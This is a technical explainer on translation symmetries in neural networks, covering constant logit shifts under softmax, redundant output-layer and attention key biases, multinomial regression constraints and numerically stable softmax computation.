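# Translation symmetries in neural networks: constant shifts of logits, the LayerNorm mean direction and redundant biases

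## What a translation symmetry is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Different parameter settings can give exactly the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the list of parameters but none of the outputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such redundancies in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A translation symmetry, one of the simplest kinds, is a fixed direction in which the parameters can move any distance without changing the fit to the data.

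Such directions commonly come from the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities; LayerNorm, a normalization step that subtracts a mean; and biases, additive constants that a neighbouring layer could often supply instead.

### Parameters, loss and training

The vector θ lists all the network's parameters. Most are entries of weight matrices, which multiply a vector of inputs, and most of the rest are biases, which the network adds after the multiplication. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data, averaged over the examples.

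A classifier computes one score per class. A language model computes one score per token, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and its vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can produce. These scores are the logits. The softmax turns a vector of logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and about 0.69 when it is one half.

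The gradient ∇L is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, replacing θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives and describes curvature. For a unit vector v, vᵀHv is the second derivative of the loss along v. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the data. L does not include weight decay here, so weight decay still changes parameters along directions where L is constant.

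### The layout of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) examines a 2.8-billion-parameter model in which this vector has 2,560 numbers. The stream starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which is a learned vector, and some designs add a second vector for the position. Each component then takes the stream as input, computes a result and adds it back to the stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes.

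The components alternate between two types. An attention layer brings in information from the current and earlier positions. It computes a score for each of them, passes the scores through a softmax and uses the resulting weights to average vectors from those positions, so a transformer contains many softmaxes besides the one at its output. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one full layer as

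h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_attention + Δ_MLP

Most designs normalize the stream before passing it to each component. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, a common replacement, rescales the vector but does not subtract the mean. As *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes, the model normalizes the stream once more after the last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Each logit is the dot product of one row with the final hidden state, plus a bias in some models.

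### The definition and its consequences

A direction v in parameter space is a translation symmetry if

L(θ + αv) = L(θ) for every θ and every real number α.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) takes v to be an indicator vector, with entries of 1 for a subset of the parameters and 0 elsewhere, so the translation adds the same number to each parameter in the subset. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) starts with a definition that allows any constant vector. The broader definition is more useful here because two biases that compensate for each other have to move in opposite directions.

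The smallest interesting example has two parameters:

L(a, b) = (a − b − 1)²

Only the difference a − b matters, so v = (1, 1) is a translation symmetry. Plotted over the (a, b) plane, the loss is a straight trough with its floor along the line a = b + 1. Every cross-section of the trough is the same, so every point on the floor has the same loss.

A softmax with cross-entropy gives the same shape. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) works through a classifier with two classes, two weights w₀ and w₁, and three training examples, all with input 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The loss depends only on w₁ − w₀ and is smallest when this difference equals log 2, which gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The loss is therefore minimized at every point (w₀, w₁) = (c, c + log 2), where c is any real number.

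Everything else about translation symmetries follows by differentiating the definition. Hold θ fixed and take the derivative with respect to α at α = 0. The right-hand side does not depend on α, so

∇L(θ) · v = 0.

The gradient is orthogonal to v everywhere, at bad settings of the parameters as well as at good ones. Now hold α fixed and differentiate with respect to θ, once and then again:

∇L(θ + αv) = ∇L(θ) and H(θ + αv) = H(θ).

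Gradient and Hessian are the same at every point of the line. Finally, differentiate the first of these two identities with respect to α. The left side gives the Hessian times v and the right side gives zero, so

H(θ)v = 0.

In the example, the gradient is 2(a − b − 1) times (1, −1), and the Hessian is the constant matrix with rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The Hessian maps (1, 1) to zero and has eigenvalue 4 along (1, −1). The gradient is (4, −4) at both (3, 0) and (103, 100). One step of gradient descent with learning rate 0.25 takes the first point to (2, 1) and the second to (102, 101). Both new points minimize the loss, and the distance between them is the same as before the step. The step also leaves a + b unchanged at each point, which is an instance of a conservation law that Kunin and colleagues derive for training in general.

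When the symmetry comes from the architecture, it holds for each training example separately, so the gradient of a random batch is also orthogonal to v. Kunin and colleagues conclude that the noise from random batches has no component in that direction.

Other continuous symmetries have weaker consequences. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, use a general identity in which the Hessian applied to the symmetry's direction and a second term containing the gradient sum to zero. The second term depends on how the symmetry's direction changes from point to point. It is guaranteed to vanish for a general symmetry only at critical points, where the gradient is zero, but it vanishes everywhere for a translation because the direction is always v. Sobotka and colleagues illustrate gradient geometry with the function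 x² + y², which is unchanged by rotation about the origin. Its gradient (2x, 2y) is orthogonal to the direction of rotation (−y, x), but its Hessian is twice the identity matrix and sends (−y, x) to (−2y, 2x). This vector is nonzero away from the origin because moving in a straight line along the tangent leaves the circle and increases the function.

A zero or nearly zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at one point does not prove that there is a translation symmetry. For example, the function a⁴ has zero curvature at a = 0 but is not constant. Trained networks have enormous numbers of nearly flat directions. Kühn and Rosenow studied an image classifier with 410,880 parameters and compared it with a version without the hidden nonlinearities, for which they predicted only 900 directions of high curvature. They attribute most of the remaining directions to symmetries that a purely linear network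 would have exactly and that the nonlinearity breaks weakly, and a smaller share to inputs that hardly vary. Translation symmetries are exact and account for only a small subset of the flat directions.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish symmetries that preserve the network's output from symmetries that preserve only the loss. Moving along the softmax's flat directions changes the logits but not the probabilities, so it preserves the output only if the output is taken to be the probabilities. Moving along the flat directions due to LayerNorm and redundant biases changes neither the logits nor the probabilities.

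### Scale symmetry, where curvature changes

Unlike translations, symmetries that multiply parameters can change the curvature of the loss. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so one can multiply its incoming weights by a positive number, divide its outgoing weights by the same number, and keep the same function. (Kunin and colleagues call this a rescale symmetry, and reserve "scale" for the case where nothing needs to be divided.) Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that this rescaling can change the gradient and the Hessian. From any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, one can reach an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen bound. In the two-parameter counterpart, L(a, b) = (ab − 1)², the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at the minimum (1, 1) and about 200 at the minimum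 (10, 0.1). *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) derives the same unlimited growth for a broad class of multiplicative symmetries. These results complicated the hypothesis that flat minima generalize better to new data, because the function, and so its performance on new data, is identical at the flat and sharp minima. Under a translation symmetry, the whole loss surface around θ + αv is a copy of the surface around θ, so the trace of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and the worst loss within a given radius are all constant along the line.

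That guarantee covers only the loss surface, and some scores called flatness measures also depend on the size of the weights. Opazo examines one of them, an upper bound on a curvature measure for the last layer. Adding the same vector to every class's row of weights leaves the exact measure unchanged, but the bound contains the squared norm of the weight matrix, which grows without limit as the added vector grows. In trained image classifiers, one such shift multiplied a loss estimate built on the bound by 100, while the probabilities and the responses of the loss changed by less than one part in ten trillion. Even fixing one class's row at zero, a common convention in statistics, doubles the bound on average compared with weights whose rows sum to zero.

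Corrections for scale symmetry can have the same side effect. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) adapts its Hessian to parameter magnitudes to reduce the ambiguity that rescaling creates. If such a correction multiplies each row and column of the Hessian by the size of the matching parameter, the corrected trace in the trough (a − b − 1)² is 2 at the minimum (1, 0) and about 40,000 at the equally good minimum (101, 100).

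### Shifts of activations and shifts of parameters

The word "shift" can be confusing because it can refer to a change in activations or in parameters. Logits are activations, which are numbers the network computes for a particular input. Adding 5 to every logit at a single prediction leaves the probabilities the same, because the common factor e⁵ cancels in the softmax. This changes no parameters, so it is not yet a statement about L(θ).

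The amount added may also differ between inputs. For an input x, the softmax gives the same output for z(x) and z(x) + c(x)**1**, where **1** is the all-ones vector and c(x) is any number. Conversely, two logit vectors with the same softmax output differ by a multiple of **1**, as *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026) notes. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) put this in matrix form in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. If the rows of a matrix are the logits for N contexts, the matrices that give the same probabilities are exactly those obtained by adding one number to every entry in a row, with the N numbers chosen independently.

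The parameters of the last layer can produce only some of the shifts that leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding the same vector c to every row of the unembedding matrix raises every logit for input x by c · h(x), where h(x) is the final hidden state. This is a translation symmetry whose shift depends on the input only through that dot product. For example, if the hidden states have a single entry, equal to 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs, adding c to every weight shifts the three sets of logits by c, 2c and 3c. Adding a constant to all the output biases, if there are any, shifts all three sets by that constant. No combination of these changes can shift only the second input's logits, although such a shift would leave the probabilities unchanged. In the model of width 2,560, a million predictions have a million independent shifts that leave the probabilities unchanged, but a common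 change to the unembedding rows can produce a space of at most 2,560 dimensions of them.

Log-probabilities are the logits minus the log of the softmax's denominator, so they are a shifted copy of the logits, with a shift that depends on the input. A last layer without a bias usually cannot output them as its logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a matrix of logits from a last layer of width D has rank at most D, while the matrix of log-probabilities can have rank D + 1. When it does, no setting of that layer's weights can produce it.

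*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows how two networks can differ when both end in a softmax layer without biases and give the same probabilities on every input. Under certain conditions, their hidden states differ by an invertible linear change of coordinates, and their rows of output weights differ by the matching change plus one vector c, common to all rows. One condition is that the differences between rows span the whole hidden space. Otherwise, some hidden direction has the same dot product with every row, and earlier layers could move h(x) along it by a different amount for each input without changing any probability.

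## Adding a constant to the output logits

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To prove this, add a number c to every logit and take the factor eᶜ out of the numerator and the denominator:

softmax(z + c**1**)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = softmax(z)ᵢ

For the logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). For (102, 101, 100), every exponential is larger by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the probabilities are the same. De Brébisson and Vincent (2016) point out in *The Z-loss* that multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016).

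The ratio of two probabilities is pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). A gap of 1 between two logits therefore makes one class about 2.72 times as probable as the other, whether the logits are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The symmetry also holds when sampling from a language model at temperature T, because dividing the logits by T before the softmax turns a shift of c into a shift of c/T, which still cancels.

### Gradient and curvature

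If class k is the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ = −z_k + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding c to every logit lowers the first term by c and raises the second by c, so ℓ does not change. The gradient of ℓ with respect to the logits is p − y, where y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The entries of p and of y each sum to 1, so the entries of the gradient sum to zero. If the first class is correct in the example above, the gradient is about (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). The same holds for targets that spread probability over several classes, such as another model's predictions, because their entries also sum to 1.

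The Hessian of ℓ with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is also the matrix of first derivatives of the softmax, which Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, use to measure how sensitive the softmax is to errors. Multiplying it by the all-ones vector gives

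(diag(p) − ppᵀ)**1** = p − p(pᵀ**1**) = p − p = 0

For any vector v, vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v equals Σpᵢvᵢ² − (Σpᵢvᵢ)², the variance of a random variable that takes the value vᵢ with probability pᵢ. This variance is zero only if all the vᵢ are equal, since the softmax gives every class a positive probability. The common shift is therefore the only direction in logit space with zero curvature, though the curvature in other directions can be tiny when the model is nearly certain.

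### Counting flat directions in the output layer

The last layer computes z = Wh + b, where h is the final hidden state with d entries, and W has one row for each of n classes or tokens. Adding a vector a to every row of W and a number β to every entry of b shifts all the logits by a · h + β, which doesn't change the softmax output. Since a has d entries and β is one more number, the layer has d + 1 independent flat directions. Kunin and colleagues describe the same directions column by column, noting that adding one number to every entry in a column of W, or to every entry of b, leaves the softmax output unchanged. Consistent with this, the gradient with respect to W for one training example is (p − y)hᵀ, so each of its columns is a multiple of p − y and sums to zero.

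These are the layer's only translation symmetries if the vectors formed by appending a 1 to each hidden state h span all d + 1 dimensions. A change ΔW and Δb leaves every probability unchanged only if ΔW h + Δb is a multiple of **1** for every h that occurs. Under the spanning condition, this requires Δb and every column of ΔW to be multiples of **1**. If the vectors don't span the space, the layer has more translation symmetries. For example, if one entry of h is zero on every input, all n weights in the matching column of W can change independently without affecting the probabilities.

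GPT-2 small has hidden states of width 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and no output bias. An untied output layer of that size has 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 weights and 768 flat directions from the common shift, or 769 with a bias. GPT-2 uses weight tying, so changing its unembedding also changes its input embeddings. In the untied layer, each column contributes one flat direction, so flat directions make up one in 50,257 of the layer's dimensions. The symmetry removes almost none of the layer's freedom to fit data, but it leaves the average row of W undetermined.

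Centring is one way to choose the constant. For an output layer without biases, *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) subtracts the average row w̄ from every row of the weight matrix W. This subtracts the mean logit, w̄ · h, from every logit, so the centred logits sum to zero for every input. In exact arithmetic, the probabilities and the cross-entropy do not change.

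### The same redundancy in multinomial logistic regression

Multinomial logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes with several categories, is a single softmax layer applied to measured variables. When every class has its own coefficient vector, the model is not identifiable, because different coefficients give the same distribution of outcomes and no amount of data can distinguish them. Statisticians therefore add a constraint. *Ridge Estimation for Multinomial Logit Models with Symmetric Side Constraints* (Zahid and Tutz, 2009) compares the two usual constraints.

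The more common constraint sets the coefficients of a reference class to zero. Subtracting the reference class's coefficient vector from every class's vector converts unconstrained coefficients to this form, as in *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach*. Each remaining coefficient then measures how a variable changes the log-odds of its class against the reference class. The symmetric alternative makes the coefficients for each variable sum to zero across classes. A coefficient then measures a variable's effect on the log of the ratio of the class's probability to the geometric mean of all the class probabilities. Both constraints give the same differences between two classes' coefficients, and so the same log-odds between those classes.

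For a single variable and three classes, the following sets of coefficients describe the same model:

| Constraint | Coefficients | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Class 3 is the reference | (3, 1, 0) | 10 |
| Class 2 is the reference | (2, 0, −1) | 5 |
| Class 1 is the reference | (0, −2, −3) | 13 |
| Coefficients sum to zero | (5/3, −1/3, −4/3) | about 4.67 |

The choice of reference class is arbitrary. It does not affect the fitted probabilities under maximum likelihood alone, but it does when the fitting procedure also penalizes large coefficients. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients to the loss. In the table, the penalty on identical predictions is 10, 5 or 13, depending on the reference class. Zahid and Tutz note that ridge estimates with different reference classes disagree even after conversion to a common form. They penalize the symmetric coefficients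 instead, which treats all classes alike.

A ridge penalty on all the coefficient vectors, with no constraint, leads to the same solution. Adding a number a to each coefficient βᵣ of one variable leaves the fit unchanged, and Σ(βᵣ + a)² is smallest when a is minus the average of the βᵣ, so the penalty selects the coefficients that sum to zero. Unpenalized parameters can still be shifted without changing the fit. According to the documentation of the programming language Racket, the penalty in glmnet, a package for penalized regression, resolves the ambiguity in the coefficients but does not apply to the intercepts (the biases), so the software centres the intercepts separately.

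With two classes, removing the redundancy gives ordinary logistic regression. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))) = σ(z₁ − z₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. The logits (1, 0) and (101, 100) both give σ(1), or about 0.731. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of course notes, recovers logistic regression by setting the second class's weight vector to zero, which amounts to making class 2 the reference.

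### Subtracting the largest logit

The symmetry also makes it possible to avoid overflow when computing the softmax. Computers store most real numbers in floating-point formats, which have a largest representable value, and exponentials quickly exceed it. According to Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2020), in *Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, the exponential of a logit overflows above about 11.0 in the 16-bit format fp16, above 88.7 in bfloat16 (another 16-bit format, with a wider range and less precision) and in 32-bit single precision, and above 710 in 64-bit double precision. The textbook softmax formula therefore fails in single precision for the logits (102, 101, 100), because all three exponentials overflow to infinity and infinity divided by infinity is undefined.

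Subtracting the largest logit before exponentiating turns (102, 101, 100) into (0, −1, −2). The exponentials are then 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and dividing by their sum, 1.503, gives the right probabilities. After this shift no exponential exceeds 1, so none can overflow. The exponentials of very negative entries may still round to zero, but they are negligible in a sum that is at least 1. Without the shift, three logits near −200 would all give exponentials of zero in single precision, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

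The loss needs the logarithm of the sum as well as the probabilities. The corresponding identity, often called the log-sum-exp trick, is

log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) = m + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ − m), where m = maxᵢ zᵢ

The log-sum-exp function rises by c when every logit rises by c, so an implementation that subtracts the largest logit m before exponentiating must add m back to the result. The function's value always lies between m and m + log n, where n is the number of logits.

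The subtraction might itself have introduced rounding errors, and Blanchard and colleagues worked out how large they could be. Let u be the format's unit roundoff, which is the largest relative error from rounding one number. Ignoring much smaller terms, and measuring the error relative to the largest probability, they proved these bounds for n logits:

- (n + 3)u for the unshifted softmax, if nothing overflows or underflows
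- (n + 2 + 2(z_max − z_min))u for the shifted softmax

The second bound grows with the range of the logits, but the errors behind that growth are in the exponentials of logits far below the maximum, and those exponentials are tiny. The authors conclude that shifting loses essentially no accuracy. The terms in n are also pessimistic, since rounding errors partly cancel. Under a probabilistic model of rounding, a small multiple of √n can replace n with high probability.

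One test of the formulas used the ten logits that a small network, trained to classify handwritten digits, produced for each of 2,500 validation images. The logits ranged from about −19 to 20. In simulated fp16 arithmetic, the unshifted log-sum-exp overflowed on 475 sets of logits, and the shifted version overflowed on none. On 92% of the remaining 2,025 sets, the two versions had exactly the same error.

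A third formula, exp(zⱼ − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)), avoids the division, and SciPy used it at the time. It had larger error bounds and was mostly less accurate in the tests, because an absolute error in the exponent becomes a relative error in the probability. *What Is the Softmax Function?* (Higham, 2021) also recommends the shifted formula with the division.

Budzinskiy and colleagues dispute Blanchard and colleagues' remark that shifting leaves the condition numbers of the softmax unchanged. A condition number measures how much a function magnifies small errors in its input. Budzinskiy and colleagues analyse the shifted calculation as a function of the n − 1 differences from the largest logit, and find that the shift raises their bound on the sensitivity by a factor of at most four. The worst case occurs when there are many classes with nearly uniform probabilities. But in exact arithmetic the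 shifted and unshifted formulas are the same function of the original logits, so an error already present in the logits has the same effect on both. The factor of four applies to the bound and does not show that the output error is four times larger. Both analyses support using the shift.

Subtracting the maximum cannot repair logits that lost precision earlier. The bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4. The logits (1002, 1001, 1000) all round to 1000, and the softmax then gives each class a probability of 1/3 instead of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The symmetry is exact for real numbers, but a large common shift can do damage in a low-precision format. This is one reason why some training recipes add a penalty called z-loss, which discourages large shifts. (De Brébisson and Vincent's Z-loss is an unrelated replacement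 for the softmax loss.)

### Outputs for which the constant matters

The proof relies on the exponential turning an added constant into a common factor and on the division cancelling that factor. Output functions that lack either property generally don't have the symmetry.

Adding a constant to every logit changes the probabilities when each label has its own sigmoid output σ(zᵢ), because these outputs are not divided by a common sum. Independent sigmoids suit problems in which several labels can be correct at once, such as identifying the objects in a photograph. The logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities (0.881, 0.731, 0.500), and adding 100 to each logit makes all three almost exactly 1. If only the first label is correct, the gradient of the summed binary cross-entropy loss at (2, 1, 0) is about (−0.119, 0.731, 0.500). Its entries sum to 1.112, which is the rate at which the loss changes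 as all the logits increase together.

The Taylor softmax, which de Brébisson and Vincent include in their comparisons, keeps the softmax's division by the sum but replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2. It gives about (0.588, 0.294, 0.118) for the logits (2, 1, 0), and adding 100 to each logit changes this to about (0.340, 0.333, 0.327). Squared error applied directly to the outputs also lacks the symmetry. The entries of its gradient sum to Σzᵢ − 1, which is zero only when the outputs sum to 1. De Brébisson and Vincent incorrectly write that the entries sum to zero, as they do for the softmax.

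Soft-capping breaks the symmetry in a language model that still ends in a softmax. It replaces each logit z with s · tanh(z/s), which is close to z when z is small and never goes beyond ±s. With s = 30, adding a constant to the logits (2, 1, 0) before the cap has these effects:

| Constant added | Logits after the cap | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 1.00, 0.00) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) |
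| 10 | (11.40, 10.53, 9.65) | (0.627, 0.264, 0.109) |
| 100 | (29.93, 29.93, 29.92) | (0.335, 0.333, 0.332) |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same because tanh is increasing, but the gaps between capped logits shrink as they approach the cap. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an uncapped logit is (pᵢ − yᵢ)(1 − tanh²(zᵢ/s)). The second factor varies across tokens, so the gradient's entries generally no longer sum to zero. When every logit is much smaller than s in magnitude, these factors are close to 1 and the symmetry holds approximately.

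A constant added after the cap would still cancel in the softmax. But the output layer's weights and biases act before the cap, so the loss is no longer exactly constant along the d + 1 directions counted above. With soft-capping, some overall logit levels therefore give a lower loss than others, even without weight decay or any other penalty.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Some transformers also use softmaxes to choose which parts of the network to run. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small matrix called the router computes one logit per expert from the vector h at each position. The layer typically runs only the k experts with the largest logits and adds up their outputs, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

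Adding the same constant to all of a router's logits changes neither their order nor their softmax, so the same experts run with the same weights. This is also true if the layer applies the softmax only to the k selected logits. For logits (2, 1, 0) and k = 2, the weights are about 0.731 and 0.269 with or without an added constant. As in the output layer, adding the same vector to every row of the router matrix therefore has no effect on the result, which gives d flat directions per router, or d + 1 with biases. Auxiliary losses that depend only on the probabilities and the selected experts, such as load-balancing losses, preserve the symmetry. Kim describes the use of z-loss on routers too, and that penalty breaks the symmetry.

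These flat directions make up a much larger share of a router's parameters than of an output layer's, because a router has few rows. With d = 768 and eight experts, a router without biases has 6,144 weights and 768 flat directions, or one for every eight weights. An untied output layer of the same width also has 768 flat directions, so twelve of these routers would have twelve times as many, or 9,216.

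A router that applies a sigmoid to each logit lacks this symmetry, even if it then divides by the sum of the results. With all three experts active, the logits (2, 1, 0) give weights of about (0.417, 0.346, 0.237), but adding 100 to each logit makes every weight almost exactly 1/3. In exact arithmetic, the shift doesn't change which k experts are chosen, because the sigmoid preserves order, but it does change how much each expert contributes.

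## Adding a constant to attention scores

The softmaxes in attention layers have the same symmetry, so in many models a set of parameters has no effect. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Each head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value from the vector xᵢ that the layer receives at position i. The score between positions i and j is the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ. (Most models divide it by the square root of the head's width, which the formulas below omit because it doesn't affect the argument.) The softmax of these scores over all j gives the attention weights that the head uses to average the values for query i.

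Each query has its own softmax, so the constant added to all of a query's scores can differ between queries. A bias in the keys usually adds a constant of this kind.

### The four terms of a score

With biases, the query is qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ + b_Q and the key is kⱼ = W_K xⱼ + b_K. Multiplying out their dot product gives four terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) + b_Q · (W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ) · b_K + b_Q · b_K

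Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, wrote out this expansion because popular implementations, including that of the language model BERT, had biases that the original formula lacked. The last two terms add up to qᵢ · b_K. GPT-2 includes position only by adding a position vector to each token's embedding, so neither term depends on j. Together they shift all of query i's scores by the same amount, and the softmax removes the shift. This also holds when a language model hides later tokens from a query, since the shift is the same for all the tokens that remain.

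The query bias still affects the attention weights because its term b_Q · (W_K xⱼ) depends on the token at position j. It raises some tokens' scores and lowers others', by the same amounts for every query. Cordonnier and colleagues call this the content term and call the first term, which depends on both the query and key tokens, the "context" term.

Consider a head of width 1 with a query of 2 and keys of 1, 0.5 and 0. The scores are (2, 1, 0) and the attention weights are about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). A key bias of 3 adds 6 to every score, giving (8, 7, 6), and the weights stay the same. For a query of −1, the same bias would lower every score by 3, which would also leave the weights unchanged. But a query bias of 1 changes the query from 2 to 3, so the scores become (3, 1.5, 0) and the weights become about (0.786, 0.175, 0.039).

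*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds an explicit term that resembles the query bias's contribution. Each head computes one number from each token and adds it to that token's score for every query. This is meant to capture the part of the attention pattern that doesn't depend on the query, which is prominent in deeper layers. A query bias already adds a number like this, but that number can depend on the token only through its key.

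### Counting the idle parameters

Every entry of a key bias is a flat direction by itself. In the output layer, by contrast, a weight can move freely only if the matching weights for all the other tokens move with it. The gradient confirms this. Writing sᵢⱼ for the score, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂b_K = Σᵢ qᵢ (Σⱼ ∂L/∂sᵢⱼ)

The inner sum is the rate at which the loss changes when all of query i's scores increase by the same amount, so it is zero for every i.

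GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of width 64. Its key biases therefore have 768 entries per layer and 9,216 in all, or about one in every 13,500 of the model's parameters.

A head without biases can have the same redundancy in its weight matrix. If some vector c has a dot product of 1 with every input xⱼ, adding ucᵀ to W_K adds the vector u to every key, exactly as a bias would. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) omits query and key biases from its analysis because the softmax nullifies some of the bias terms and constant directions in the input can reproduce the others.

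### Tests on trained models

If the gradient is zero, training should leave key biases where they started. Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, observed this while studying a cheap way to adapt BERT to new tasks, which trains only the model's biases and a small classifier. They measured the average absolute change in each bias vector. On RTE, a task about whether one text implies another, the key biases had zero change in every layer, while the query biases and the biases of the first MLP matrix changed the most. Plots for other tasks looked very similar. Training the query biases without the other biases gave 86.8% accuracy on QNLI, a question-answering task, compared with 68.7% for a frozen model. (Weight decay would still shrink them, so any decay must have been too weak to notice.)

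Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, independently proved the redundancy and tested it by overwriting the biases of trained models. They used the base and large versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and of BART, a model that reads one text and generates another. They set all the entries of one type of bias to 0, 1, 10 or random numbers between −5 and 5, then ran 100 Wikipedia sentences through the models. Changing the key biases moved the entries of the final hidden states by at most about 10⁻⁴ in RoBERTa-base and 10⁻⁵ in the other models, which the researchers attribute to rounding. Changing the query biases moved some entries by roughly 1 to 100.

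They also measured the accuracy of RoBERTa-large models on three classification tasks after replacing biases with random numbers between −5 and 5:

| Task | Original biases | Random key biases | Random query biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.44% | 96.44% | 70.07% |
| MNLI (textual inference) | 90.60% | 90.60% | 41.01% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.14% | 92.14% | 64.34% |

These experiments check an algebraic identity, so they mainly show that real implementations follow the formula closely enough for it to apply. Namazifar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base from scratch on Wikipedia text, with three random seeds for each setting. Removing the key biases changed the average test loss from 2.9251 to 2.9250 for GPT-2 and from 5.8890 to 5.8909 for RoBERTa. Neither difference was statistically significant. Key biases don't affect the gradients of the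 other parameters, so in exact arithmetic, runs with and without them would have had identical losses if they had used the same starting weights and batches.

Removing key biases eliminates a negligible share of the trainable parameters in ordinary training but a larger share in BitFit, where most trainable parameters are biases. When BART-large was fine-tuned with BitFit on a summarization task, freezing the key biases cut the number of trainable parameters by 11.1%. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 40.67 when the key biases were frozen and 40.66 when they were trained.

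### Attention as a parameter-identification problem

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, treats the key bias as one part of a larger identifiability problem, like the one in multinomial logistic regression. Without biases, a head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_KᵀW_Q, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix S and W_K by the inverse transpose of S leaves the scores unchanged. If the head has biases, they must be multiplied by the same matrices. This creates d² redundant dimensions in a head of width d, or 4,096 per head in GPT-2 small, compared with 64 from the key bias. These symmetries are multiplicative, so only the key bias gives translations.

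When the heads split the model's width equally, as they usually do, the multiplicative redundancy accounts for 1/(2H) of the attention weights, where H is the number of heads. That is half of the weights for one head and 1/24 for twelve. Morrow suggests that part of the benefit of using many heads may come from having fewer redundant parameters, though the experiments don't isolate that effect.

The experiments do support the result about biases. Morrow trained nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of GPT, on Shakespeare's text for 5,000 steps. The gradients of the key biases were numerically zero with both plain gradient descent and AdamW, a common adaptive optimizer. The gradients of the query biases were small but distinguishable from zero.

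### Position encodings that preserve the symmetry

Whether the key bias cancels depends on how the model represents position. The original transformer added fixed vectors of sines and cosines to the token embeddings. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that adding these vectors only shifts the input to attention, so the attention layer's parameters have the same symmetries as they would without them.

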